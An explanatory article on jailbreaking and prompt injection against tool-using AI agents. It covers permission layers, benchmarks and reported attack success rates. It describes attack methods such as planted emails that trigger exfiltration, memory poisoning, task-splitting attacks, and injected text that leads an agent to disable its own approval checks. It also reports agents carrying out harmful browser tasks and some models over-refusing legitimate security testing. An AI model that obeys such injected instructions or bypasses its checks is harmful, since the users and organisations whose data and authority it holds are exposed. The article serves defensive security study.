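# Jailbreaking AI agents that use tools: permissions, tool calls, data filters and what an attacker must know

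## How an agent reaches tools and data, and what it means to jailbreak one

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop in which it can call tools, read the results and decide what to do next. Ordinary software reads what the model writes and acts on it, so an agent's output can send an email or transfer money, whereas a chatbot's output is only displayed as text. Companies that deploy agents put checks at several points: developers train the model to refuse certain requests, administrators limit what its tools may do, and filters inspect the text going in and out. An attacker who wants a forbidden action has to persuade the model to attempt it and also get past any tool limits and filters that would block it.

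Before agents, "jailbreaking" meant getting a chatbot to write something its developers had trained it to refuse. With an agent, it may mean getting it to take a forbidden action, and the attacker may never have talked to the agent directly.

For example, a hypothetical mail assistant works for one employee of a company and has four tools: `search_mail` finds messages in the employee's mailbox, `read_file` opens documents on the company's shared drive, `fetch_page` downloads a web page, and `send_mail` sends a message from the employee's address.

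### The loop and the tool call

The model never runs these tools itself. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the developer specifies which operations exist and what inputs they take, the model outputs a structured request for one of them, and other software executes it. That software is the harness, the program around the model that passes it text, checks its tool calls and runs them. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical agent as a model operating inside a harness, rather than a model with accessories attached.

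Suppose the employee asks for the total on the print shop's March invoice. The loop then runs like this:

1. The harness sends the model the request, together with a description of each of the four tools.
2. The model answers with a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and supplies its arguments. Here it names `search_mail`.
3. The harness checks the call and runs the search.
4. The harness adds the result to the conversation as text and sends everything back to the model.
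5. The model either makes another call, which returns the harness to step 3, or writes its answer, which ends the loop.

OpenAI's *Function calling* sets out much the same cycle for that company's models. In the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which tool providers describe their tools to agents and receive calls, the tool call in step 2 looks like this (real messages also carry an identifier and version fields):

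```json
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "search_mail",
            "arguments": {"query": "print shop invoice March"}}}
```

And this is the result that the harness passes back:

```json
{"result": {"content": [{"type": "text",
    "text": "From: accounts@printshop.example. March invoice. Total: 412 euros."}],
  "isError": false}}
```

The call contains only a tool name and arguments, so a harness that inspects it can identify the requested action but not why the model chose it or whose words prompted the choice.

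The developer specifies the format of a tool call in advance. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, a tool definition consists of a name, a plain-text description of what the tool does and when to use it, and a schema that states the expected inputs in machine-readable form. A schema can require that a message's recipient be text, or restrict a field to a fixed list of values. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes calls conform to the schema reliably, but a call that conforms can still send the wrong document to the wrong person.

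Tool definitions reach the model as text. Anthropic's interface builds a special system prompt from them (the system prompt is the block of instructions that precedes a conversation), and OpenAI injects them into the system message. Tool results also arrive as text, in the same context window, which is the text the model reads before it writes its next output. The context window therefore holds the invoice email, the employee's request and the company's standing instructions together. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) identifies this as the root of the security problem, because no cryptographically enforced boundary separates instructions from data, and the model settles conflicts between them by learned habit rather than by a hard rule.

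### What MCP standardises, and what it leaves open

Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). Before there was a shared standard, every new tool needed its own integration code. MCP is now very widely used, with close to half a billion downloads of its main software kits a month, according to the project's July 2026 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

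In the MCP standard, the host is the AI application, and servers are programs that offer tools. The host runs one client, or connector, per server. If the mail assistant used MCP, the mail system and the shared drive might each have a server. MCP specifies how a server lists and describes its tools, how a client calls one, and what form the result takes. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* states that MCP does not dictate how the application uses its model or manages the text it collects.

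Much of the security therefore falls to whoever builds the application. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to validate inputs and implement access controls. It only recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call and that clients ask for confirmation before sensitive operations, and it mandates no particular way of involving the user. An application can run every call without asking and still comply with the protocol. Servers can also supply optional annotations describing a tool's behaviour, which clients must treat as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

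MCP is also designed to keep servers separate. According to Model Context Protocol, a server should receive only the information it needs, not the whole conversation, and the host enforces this boundary. But the host also merges the tools of all connected servers into a single registry for the model. The separation does not extend to the model's context window, where a tool description from one provider appears beside a result from another.

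### Three layers, in order

The model, the permissions and the filters are each a layer, meaning a check that an attack must pass. Suppose the mail assistant has opened a contract on the shared drive and would next send it to an address outside the company.

The model is the first layer. It may decline to produce the `send_mail` call because of its safety training or because the company's system prompt forbids sending contracts out. Model vendors also try to teach their models whose text should carry more weight. *SoK* (2026), which introduces the PIAtlas classification of injection attacks, summarizes vendor documents and places the provider's system prompt in the top tier of authority. The developer's prompt and tool schemas come next, though MCP descriptions do not share that rank. All of these behaviors depend on how well the model's training worked.

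If the model does make the call, permissions determine whether it goes through. The harness may forbid the tool, or hold the message until the employee approves it. The mail service separately checks the scope of the assistant's access token, which is the set of operations the token allows. A token scoped only to reading mail cannot be used to send it. Zhou and colleagues describe such permissions as declarative rules that the harness enforces while the agent runs, replacing constraints that would otherwise be in a prompt. Even if an attacker fully controls the model, the model cannot change these rules by producing text.

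Filters are the third layer, and they check content. When an agent tries to send data out, a filter might recognise the contract as confidential, or an egress control (a limit on the addresses to which an agent or its display may send requests) might block the destination. Both are meant to prevent exfiltration, the movement of private data to a place the attacker can read. Filters can also scan an incoming email or web page before the model reads it.

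An attack may need to break only one of the three. If the token allows sending and no filter reads outgoing mail, the model's refusal is the only obstacle. The assistant's final reply does not reveal whether an attack worked, because it can read "Here is your summary" after the assistant has sent the contract. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 116 jailbreak attacks and 63 defences, make this point about agents generally. They separate jailbreaks visible in the final response from unsafe behaviour in an intermediate component, such as planning, memory or tool use, because a safe response does not guarantee that the earlier steps were safe.

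### Two attackers

The attacker may be the employee using the mail assistant, who might ask it to write and send a fraudulent message to the whole accounts department. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, call this person a malicious user and note that most earlier literature on language-model safety addressed this threat. A malicious user writes the request directly, sees the reply and can try again with different wording.

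The other attacker is an outsider who controls only content that the agent reads. Li and colleagues call this an external attacker, who works through web pages, data sources or the responses of outside services. Anyone who knows the employee's address can send an email that the mail assistant could find with `search_mail`, and anyone with a website can hope that the assistant opens it with `fetch_page`. The outsider has to write the text without conversing with the assistant, and usually cannot see what the assistant does with it.

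The employee and the outsider also stand to gain different things. The employee already has access to the mailbox and the drive, so gains little by steering the assistant into them; the harm lies in what the assistant will write or do on request. The outsider has no access to either and uses the employee's through the assistant. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. Even if the assistant's permissions match the employee's exactly, they make everything the employee may do available to the outsider.

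Mia and colleagues assume an attacker who may control both the user's input and outside content but cannot alter the trusted system prompt, the model's parameters or the infrastructure. They also consider a stronger attacker who knows the model's internals or the details of its defences.

### Jailbreak and injection

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model or agent break an explicit safety rule or policy it was meant to follow. An indirect prompt injection is a set of instructions that an outsider plants in content the agent reads while working for someone else. One attack can be both, because the first term describes an attack's effect and the second describes how it reaches the agent.

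Researchers disagree on how to distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the jailbreaker is typically the user, while injection exploits the mixing of trusted and untrusted text. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines jailbreaking formally. Let **O** be the set of all objectives the agent may ever pursue, and let *o*₀ be the objective that the user's prompt expresses. The prompt is a jailbreak if *o*₀ ∉ **O**. A request for help with a bioweapon falls outside the set in any context. A user who gets a sales agent to reveal its pricing method has only overridden a higher-ranking instruction, because the same request might be proper in an internal audit. This is direct prompt injection, in which the override comes from the user's own input. An agent could resist every jailbreak under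 this definition and still be vulnerable to direct injection.

The formal definition starts from the user's prompt, so it doesn't cover an outsider who jailbreaks an agent through an email. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) covers this case by treating injection and jailbreaking as successive steps. Injection brings the attacker's instructions into the context, and a jailbreak then gets the model to follow instructions it would otherwise refuse. *SoK* holds that the two categories overlap and neither contains the other. On that account, an attack is an injection only if there is a trusted instruction to override, so a role-play trick sent to a model with no system prompt is a jailbreak but not an injection.

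Mia and colleagues give the most useful rule for agents. They separate how an attack enters from what the attacker wants to achieve, and they count an injection as a jailbreak only when it gets past an explicit safety policy, whether the model's or the agent's, and causes something the policy prohibits. The prohibited result may be text, a reasoning step, a stored memory, a tool call or an executed action. Injections that only redirect an authorised task do not count.

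Under this rule, an employee who persuades the mail assistant to send the fraudulent message has jailbroken it without any injection. If a web page gets the assistant to recommend one brand of printer over another, that is an injection but not a jailbreak. An email that makes it send the contract to a stranger is both if company policy forbids sending contracts out, and only an injection if the company never wrote such a policy. The classification therefore depends partly on the company's written policies. This is awkward, but a jailbreak seems to require an existing rule to break.

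Many sources use these terms more loosely. *The Promptware Kill Chain* observes that people often use them interchangeably, and Li and colleagues apply "jailbreak prompts" to text planted on web pages, including a bland invitation to fill in a form. For someone securing an agent, the label matters less than the failure, so both kinds of attack are relevant here whenever they defeat a policy or a permission.

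### AgentDojo and the attack success rate

Much of the experimental work on injection uses the same test bed, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates workplaces in which an agent carries out ordinary errands while some of the data it reads contains an attacker's instructions. Each of its four environments has its own tools and its own state, the full record of the emails, files, bookings or balances that the tools can read and change.

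| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (mail, calendar, cloud drive) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

A security case pairs one user task with one attacker goal from the same environment. In a banking case, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill while the attacker wants money sent to a different account. The 629 cases cover every such pair. The paper reports 70 tools in one place and 74 in another, and the counts for the four environments add up to 74.

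Each user task comes with a reference list of the tool calls needed to solve it. The designers use that list to place the injected text where an outsider could plausibly write and the agent will look. The resulting success rate measures how often the attack works once an agent encounters it, and leaves out the difficulty of getting an agent to open the right email or page.

Ordinary code checks whether an attack worked. One function checks the user's task by examining the agent's answer and comparing the state before and after the run, and a separate function checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal. Some earlier benchmarks used a second language model as the judge, but Debenedetti and colleagues avoided this because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

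The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker's goal is carried out:

attack success rate = cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal ÷ all cases attempted

AgentDojo reports the attack success rate alongside two measures of usefulness. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent solves when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent solves the user's task with no adversarial side effects. The attack success rate means little without these measures, because an agent that can't do anything would have a rate of zero.

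The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. AgentDojo can score a collection of attacks together, recording a success if any one of them works on a given case. If one attack succeeds on 100 of the 629 cases and another succeeds on a different 100, each scores 16 per cent alone and the pair scores 32 per cent. This pooled rate approximates that of an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs or adjusts for a particular defence, unlike a static attack, which takes no account of the defence. Debenedetti and colleagues made the benchmark extensible so that researchers could add new attacks as new defences appeared.

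The attacker in AgentDojo is always the outsider, and its scoring measures only whether the attacker's goal was achieved. One of the travel goals is to make the agent book the most expensive hotel in Paris. AgentDojo counts that booking as a successful attack, but under the rule of Mia and colleagues it would be a jailbreak only if an explicit safety policy prohibited it.

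## The model's own refusals when the output is an action

The model can stop a harmful tool call only by not writing it. To encourage this, developers train it to refuse harmful requests and to give some sources of instructions more weight than others. If the employee asks the mail assistant to write a fraudulent message, only the refusal training helps, because the employee is allowed to instruct the assistant. The weighting of sources matters more when an outsider plants a request in an email, because the requested action, such as forwarding a contract, is often innocent. The model then has to detect that the request didn't come from the employee.

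### How a model learns to decline

Most developers train refusals with reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, according to *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025). The model answers many requests, people or another model grade the answers, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make well-graded answers more likely. If the graders rate refusing to write a phishing email above writing one, the model becomes more likely to refuse that request and similar ones.

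A model whose context window contains *c* produces output *y* with probability *p*(*y* | *c*). Safety training lowers *p*(harmful call | *c*) for contexts similar to those in the training data, but not to zero, and it guarantees nothing about new kinds of context. A jailbreaker therefore searches for a *c* in which the harmful call is still likely. A permission check in the harness does not depend on the context in this way.

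Developers teach the model to rank its sources in much the same way, by rewarding it for following the higher-ranking source when two conflict. The system prompt outranks the user, and the user outranks tool results, which the model should treat as information rather than instructions. A well-trained mail assistant that finds an email asking for the contract would ignore the request or mention it to the employee.

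Nothing in the model's input enforces this order, because instructions and data arrive together as what *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) calls one undifferentiated sequence of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). Chat formats put a marker before each message to show who sent it, but the markers are also tokens, and the model follows them only because it was trained to.

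The ranking is also hard to learn because the right behaviour varies. A model that ignored all instructions in tool results would be safer but much less useful, because users sometimes want those instructions followed. If the employee says "do whatever the print shop's email asks", the model should follow the email's instructions, though probably not an instruction to send the shop every contract on the drive.

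Anthropic's tests show that the system prompt affects a model's refusals. Its system cards, which report on a model's abilities and risks, compare models with and without the safety instructions in the system prompt of its chat product, claude.ai. The card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports that the model handled harmful requests better with these instructions than through the programming interface with no system prompt, and the card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports a similar improvement. These were tests of conversation, but they matter to anyone building an agent on the programming interface, who starts without those instructions.

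### Refusals in chat and in a browser

Early safety training took place mostly in chat, and Kumar and colleagues tested whether it carried over to agents that operate a web browser. They assembled 100 harmful tasks, called BrowserART, and paired each with a chat version. For example, a chat request to write an email persuading someone to reveal a social security number became a browser task to write that email to a particular address. In 47 tasks the harm was in the text the agent produced, while in the other 53, such as repeatedly trying to log in to someone else's account, it was in a series of clicks and page visits, most of them harmless individually.

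The researchers built 40 imitation websites for 77 of the tasks, so no post or message reached a real person. The other 23 tasks needed the real internet or demonstration sites, and the researchers watched those runs so they could step in. A language model judged most of the results, while ordinary code counted clicks or login attempts in ten tasks. Both methods checked whether the agent tried to carry out the harmful instruction, whether or not the attempt would have worked.

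Without a jailbreak, GPT-4o attempted 12 per cent of the harmful requests as a chatbot and 74 per cent of the browser tasks as an agent. Jailbreaking techniques developed for chatbots raised the agent's rate to 100 per cent. An agent built on OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason before answering, attempted 68 per cent of the tasks under the same kind of attack. When people just reworded the requests, the GPT-4o agent attempted 98 of the 100 tasks and the o1-preview agent attempted 63.

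The browser requests added details to the chat requests, such as a recipient, so that the agent could finish without help. These details don't seem to excuse the agent for complying, since a request to write a blackmail letter and send it to a named address is, if anything, easier to recognise as harmful than a request to write one. The agent's context also contained long page descriptions and a record of its past actions, which looked little like the conversations in which the model had learned to refuse.

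Those results describe models from 2024, and developers have since trained and tested for this weakness. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards, reports that Claude Mythos Preview refused 94 per cent of malicious computer-use requests, up from 87 per cent (Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*). That figure isn't directly comparable with GPT-4o's 26 per cent refusal rate on BrowserART, because the tests differ, but the size of the gap suggests that agents have become much better at refusing plainly malicious requests.

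More refusals can mean more mistaken ones. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 covers cyber-related tests in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but it also refused legitimate ones more often. Those mistaken refusals hinder security teams that need an agent to test their own systems.

Even in recent models, refusals in chat and in agents can differ, so a developer has to test both. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful chat requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but refused malicious coding and computer-use tasks about as often as they did. Its chat results were the weaker ones, whereas in 2025 models that behaved well in chat could behave badly as agents.

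### Unsafe steps behind a safe answer

BrowserART counted attempts, while AgentHarm, a benchmark published in 2025, tests whether an agent can complete harmful tasks that take several steps and tools. Completion matters because a jailbroken model that can no longer use its tools properly does little damage. According to Mia and colleagues, AgentHarm supplies its own tools and includes jailbreak prompts. It covers only English and single-message attacks, so it does not test attacks that a malicious user builds up over a long conversation.

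Mia and colleagues used AgentHarm in one of two experiments published in September 2026. Both used the same simple agent, with tools, a memory and a model that wrote the final answer. Unless they specified otherwise, a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, chose the tools. The final answer came from either the same model or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. (The numbers 4B and 8B give the models' sizes in billions of parameters.)

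The first experiment scored only the final answer. On 200 plainly harmful prompts with no jailbreak, the Qwen version gave harmful help 3.7 per cent of the time and the Llama version 2.5 per cent. The researchers then ran nine known jailbreak attacks against the Llama version, using 50 harmful instructions from another collection. The attacks succeeded 34 per cent of the time on average, with individual rates ranging from 0 to 76 per cent. An attacker can choose the method that works best, so the highest rate matters more than the average.

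Several added defences reduced these rates but had side effects. Paraphrasing cut the average to 0.7 per cent but raised the share of harmless prompts that the agent wholly or partly refused from 8 per cent to a third. Aligner, a second model that revises unsafe answers, cut the average to 4.2 per cent, but on plainly harmful prompts with no jailbreak it raised the rate of harmful help from 2.5 to 23.8 per cent. Prompt Guard stopped every attack but also rejected every harmless prompt in the test.

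In the second experiment, the researchers examined what the agent did before it answered. They used AgentHarm's chat version, the Llama model for the final answer, and three further attacks. AgenticRed automatically evolves jailbreak prompts, TRACE targets the agent's planning by breaking a harmful task into parts, and MINJA plants material in the agent's memory for it to retrieve later. The table gives results for the two attacks that the researchers scored on planning and for one defence, Self-Eval, in which the model assesses itself.

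| Condition | Harmful final answers | Unsafe planning | Unsafe tool interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 13.5% | 26.0% | 75.0% |
| AgenticRed | 25.0% | 35.1% | 60.6% |
| TRACE | 11.5% | 91.5% | 68.4% |
| TRACE with Self-Eval | 0.0% | 93.6% | 78.6% |

TRACE raised the share of unsafe planning from about a quarter to more than nine tenths, yet the final answers were slightly safer than with no attack. Someone who read only those answers would conclude that TRACE had failed. Self-Eval removed the last harmful answers but left the planning as unsafe as before, and it raised the average time from 122 to 503 seconds.

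In MINJA, similarly, the agent retrieved the planted material every time and 93 per cent of its memory content was unsafe, yet harmful final answers rose only from 13.5 to 17.3 per cent. With Self-Eval, harmful answers fell to zero, but the memory remained poisoned, so a later task could still draw on it.

The tool results are harder to interpret. When the agent received a plain harmful request, with no attack, three quarters of its tool interactions were unsafe, though it then usually declined to give a harmful answer. The unsafe share was lower under both AgenticRed and TRACE, so the attacks did not cause most of the unsafe tool use.

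The sample was also small. The final-answer percentages all fit a set of 52 tasks, in which case the difference between TRACE and no attack is one task. The planning percentages seem to have different denominators. AgenticRed's apparent increase from 26.0 to 35.1 per cent could be 13 unsafe plans out of 50 and then 13 out of 37, with no increase in the number of unsafe plans. TRACE's effect on planning is far too large to be explained by different denominators.

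Both models are small, and frontier models may refuse much earlier in a task. The design may also have widened the gap between steps and answers. If Qwen chose the tools and Llama wrote the reply, as in the standard setup, some of the safe answers may only show that Llama refused what Qwen had already begun. For these reasons, the percentages should not be applied to a large commercial agent. The experiment still establishes that testing only final answers can miss nearly all of an attack's effect, and real agents often divide work between models too.

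### What current system cards report

Recent system cards report the attack success rate for injections, which depends heavily on the test conditions. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) breaks down its results by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. VentureBeat reports that all 200 injection attempts failed in a constrained coding environment, but many succeeded in a graphical interface, where the agent uses windows and buttons as a person would.

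The later results in the table are from a general injection test by the security firm Gray Swan, reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*.

| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
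| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Fable 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.8% |
| Mythos 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.6% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |

The number of attempts changes what the percentage means. If every attempt on the graphical interface had an independent 17.8 per cent chance, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

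1 − (1 − 0.178)^*k*

If the attempts were independent, the success rate would be about 95 per cent after 15 attempts and practically 100 per cent after 200. The observed rate after 200 was 78.6 per cent, so they were not independent. Some cases must have been easy and others very resistant. Repeated attempts help an attacker a great deal, but apparently not in every case.

Opus 5's 2.0 per cent is the share of cases in which an attacker succeeds at least once within 15 attempts, so the average success rate per attempt lies between 0.13 and 2.0 per cent. It is near the bottom of that range if the successful attacks rarely work more than once, and near the top if they work every time. The rate per attempt matters to an outsider who can send only one email, but an attacker who can send hundreds cares about the cumulative rate, which 15 attempts may be too few to estimate.

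Opus 5 also resisted every injection in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. This is striking, given that OpenAI had acknowledged the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. But zero successes in 129 trials is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. This limit also assumes that future attacks will resemble the tested ones, and attackers have good reason to try different ones.

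The small gap between Fable 5 (2.8 per cent) and Mythos 5 (2.6 per cent) may reflect chance or a difference in safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, with stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) indicates that this was also true of earlier versions, so the two figures are probably measurements of one model.

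These figures are all for models older than Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026 with a system card that again covers prompt injection in agents. None is for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Google's Gemini 4. A fair comparison of those three models would need the same tools, attacks, number of attempts and choice of safeguards. It would also have to test prompt injection separately from malicious user requests, because a model that is good at ignoring instructions in a stranger's email may still do what a dishonest employee asks.

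Even within the table, Opus 4.6's 57.1 per cent and Opus 5's 2.0 per cent are not directly comparable, because the first figure allows 200 attempts on a graphical interface and the second allows 15 on a different test. The fall from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 per cent for Opus 5 is better evidence that injection has become harder, because both models faced Gray Swan's test with 15 attempts.

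## Permissions on tools and APIs

Even the most resistant models sometimes write a harmful tool call, and ordinary software then decides whether anything comes of it. Suppose the employee asks the mail assistant to summarise the week's email. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to send out a contract. The model follows it, opens the contract with `read_file`, and then writes this call:

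```json
{"name": "send_mail",
 "arguments": {"to": "j.doe@outsider.example",
               "subject": "Contract",
               "attachment": "contract-2026.pdf"}}
```

A carefully built system would put the call through six checks. Their order varies between products, and some products lack one or more of them.

| Check | Information available | Information missing |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tool on the list? | The tool's name and the list | Whether this task needs the tool |
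| Do the arguments fit the schema? | Their names, types and permitted values | Whether this person should get this file |
| Does a policy allow the call? | The call and the administrator's rules | Why the model made the call |
| Does the employee approve? | Whatever the prompt displays | Often, the email that led to the call |
| Which credential does the harness attach? | The tokens it holds for the employee | Whose instruction the call carries out |
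| Does the mail service accept the request? | The token, its scopes and the message | Whose instruction the call carries out |

### Tool names

The harness gives the model a list of tools, and a call to any other tool should fail. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server answers such a call with an "unknown tool" error, and it can leave tools off its list if the caller's scopes don't permit them. But the server can't enforce a restriction set elsewhere. If an administrator switches off `send_mail` in the assistant's own settings while the mail server still offers it, only the harness can stop the call.

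In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that this simple check was sometimes missing. They examined eight widely used coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. To see how each agent worked, they intercepted its traffic with the model and read or reverse-engineered its code. They withheld the products' names while the vendors dealt with the findings.

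Either the model provider's interface or the harness can check that a tool name is on the list of tools offered to the model, but no standard specified which one should. The interfaces for OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models did this check. Anthropic's did not, so a harness that relied on it for this check could run a tool outside the list. Other agents extracted tool calls from the model's text with their own code, which also skipped the check. In two of the eight products, an attacker who could influence the model's output could call tools that the user had disabled. One of these two agents wrote files while in read-only mode.

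Anthropic has since added a setting that restricts the tokens the model can produce, so that every call names a real tool and fits its schema, according to its *Strict tool use*. The setting entered public beta in November 2025, according to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*. Developers have to turn it on in each tool's definition. With any model, a harness can also check the name in each call against the list of real tools in a few lines of code.

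### Schemas

The schema for `send_mail` probably requires the recipient to be text in the form of an email address. The stranger's address meets that requirement, so the call passes.

In *HALLPERM*, Alam, Ahad and colleagues tested whether models stay within a tool's schema when a task calls for more than the schema allows. They built six tools. For five of them, the server accepted risky parameters that the schema did not mention, such as a delete option on a file tool. The prompts asked for things that only these hidden parameters could do. There was no attacker, but one of the two system prompts encouraged the models to accomplish the task with the tool.

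Across 768 cases, 16 models supplied a risky hidden parameter only six times (0.78 per cent), and all six cases came from open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. A stricter system prompt lowered the rate from 0.93 to 0.60 per cent, but six cases are too few for the difference to mean much. A server can remove the problem by rejecting any parameter that its schema does not declare.

The models' accompanying text was much worse. In about 66 per cent of cases, it claimed or implied a privileged action, such as running code outside its sandbox (a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach). Alam and colleagues call this unsafe intent, but the figure measures what the models wrote, not any damage. In the paper's main example, the claim is false because the call contains only the documented parameter and the server would run the code inside the sandbox as usual.

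A schema can block a harmful value only if the developer can list the acceptable ones in advance. The code-running tool takes a program as text, so its schema accepts destructive programs as well as harmless ones. If the mail assistant's `to` field accepted only colleagues' addresses, the schema would reject the stranger's address, but it would also reject the address of the company's outside lawyer.

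### Allow-lists

An allow-list specifies the tools, commands or destinations that the harness will accept without a person's approval. The company might let the assistant search mail and write to colleagues freely, but require approval for any message to an outside address. The harness would then hold the contract for approval, even without detecting that a stranger had asked for it.

Such rules are easy to apply to an email address but much harder to apply to a command line, where one line can contain several commands. Lee and colleagues studied eight coding agents, and only two caught every form of combined command the researchers tried. Another agent looked for an allowed command anywhere in the line instead of working out which command would run, so a harmful line could pass.

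Some of the agents also let the model influence its own permissions, which a permission check is supposed to prevent. One stored its user-approval setting in a file that it could edit without approval, so text on a web page could lead it to turn approval off and then run commands. In another, the model's output included a field stating whether a tool call needed approval, and the harness followed it. The first agent also let extension developers decide whether their own tools needed approval. Of the ten most installed extensions that offered tools, seven required no approval.

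Lee and colleagues combined weaknesses like these to run arbitrary commands through five of the eight agents and extract files from anywhere on the computer through four, without the user approving anything. Two of the 15 problems they reported led to fixes with public vulnerability numbers, but vendors declined to fix some of the other reported behaviour because they considered it intended. The vendors argued largely that the user starts the attack, for instance by opening a web page. That defence seems weak, because the product is meant to open web pages and act on them. The researchers recommend stricter default policies, an independent check on tool calls between the model and the agent, and a sandbox around the whole agent to limit the harm from commands that get past the other checks.

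### AgentDojo's tool filter

A harness can also shorten the list of tools for each task. Debenedetti and colleagues tested such a tool filter on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The model reads the user's request and picks the tools it will need, and the harness removes the others before the model reads any outside data. If the user asked for a summary of the week's email, the mail assistant would pick `search_mail` and would no longer have `send_mail` when it read the stranger's message.

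The filter reduced the attack success rate to 7.5 per cent, compared with 47.7 per cent for the same kind of attack against an undefended GPT-4o in the same paper. It worked well because many of the user tasks only read data, while the attacker's goals required the agent to send or change something.

In 17 per cent of the test cases, however, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack. If all the attacks that still succeeded came from those cases, the success rate there was about 44 per cent, close to the rate with no defence. This would fit a filter that stops nearly all attacks that need an extra tool but none of the others. The match may be partly coincidence, because some attacker goals were much harder than others and the model may sometimes have picked more tools than it needed.

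Newer models resist these injections better than GPT-4o did, so the 7.5 per cent is out of date. The 17 per cent is less dated because it depends on the tasks and the design of the tools. Splitting one broad tool into several narrow ones would lower it, but a better model would not. Attacks that use only permitted tools are therefore a separate problem from how well the model resists injections.

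Sometimes the model can't choose its tools in advance. If the employee says "do whatever the print shop's email asks", the assistant has to read the email first. Debenedetti and colleagues also warn that in long conversations, an attacker could inject an instruction to wait until the user sets a task that makes the needed tool available. Limiting the tools also doesn't help if the attacker only wants to influence the answer, for example by getting the agent to recommend a particular hotel.

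### User approval

If the harness holds the message, the employee gets a prompt asking whether to send it. The Model Context Protocol recommends that clients show a tool's inputs before calling it, to prevent accidental or malicious data leaks. An employee who had asked only for a summary would very likely notice something was wrong if they read a prompt that named the contract and an unknown recipient.

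Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the permission prompts in its coding agent. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. Users also rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposed, so they don't approve everything by reflex, though they may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

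Anthropic also directly tested users' attention to permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to an obviously dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

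The testers may have been less careful than they would be at work, because the study's environment put none of their own files at risk. On the other hand, they knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, and the comparison favoured its product. Even so, the fall over a session is hard to attribute to the artificial setting alone. It fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people who must keep clicking stop paying attention.

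Users who tire of permission prompts also change their settings. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rules for running shell commands without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5 per cent allowed every command and another 43 per cent allowed interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission prompts bypassed. An administrator who relies on user approval therefore needs to know how many users still have it turned on.

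Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's non-enterprise plans have started in auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each tool call. The classifier is a model trained to sort actions into safe and unsafe, and it blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Auto mode also ignores users' broadest allow-rules, which would otherwise let commands skip the classifier. But a classifier can make mistakes that a fixed rule can't. When the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding work, the classifier missed 12 per cent of them at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it.

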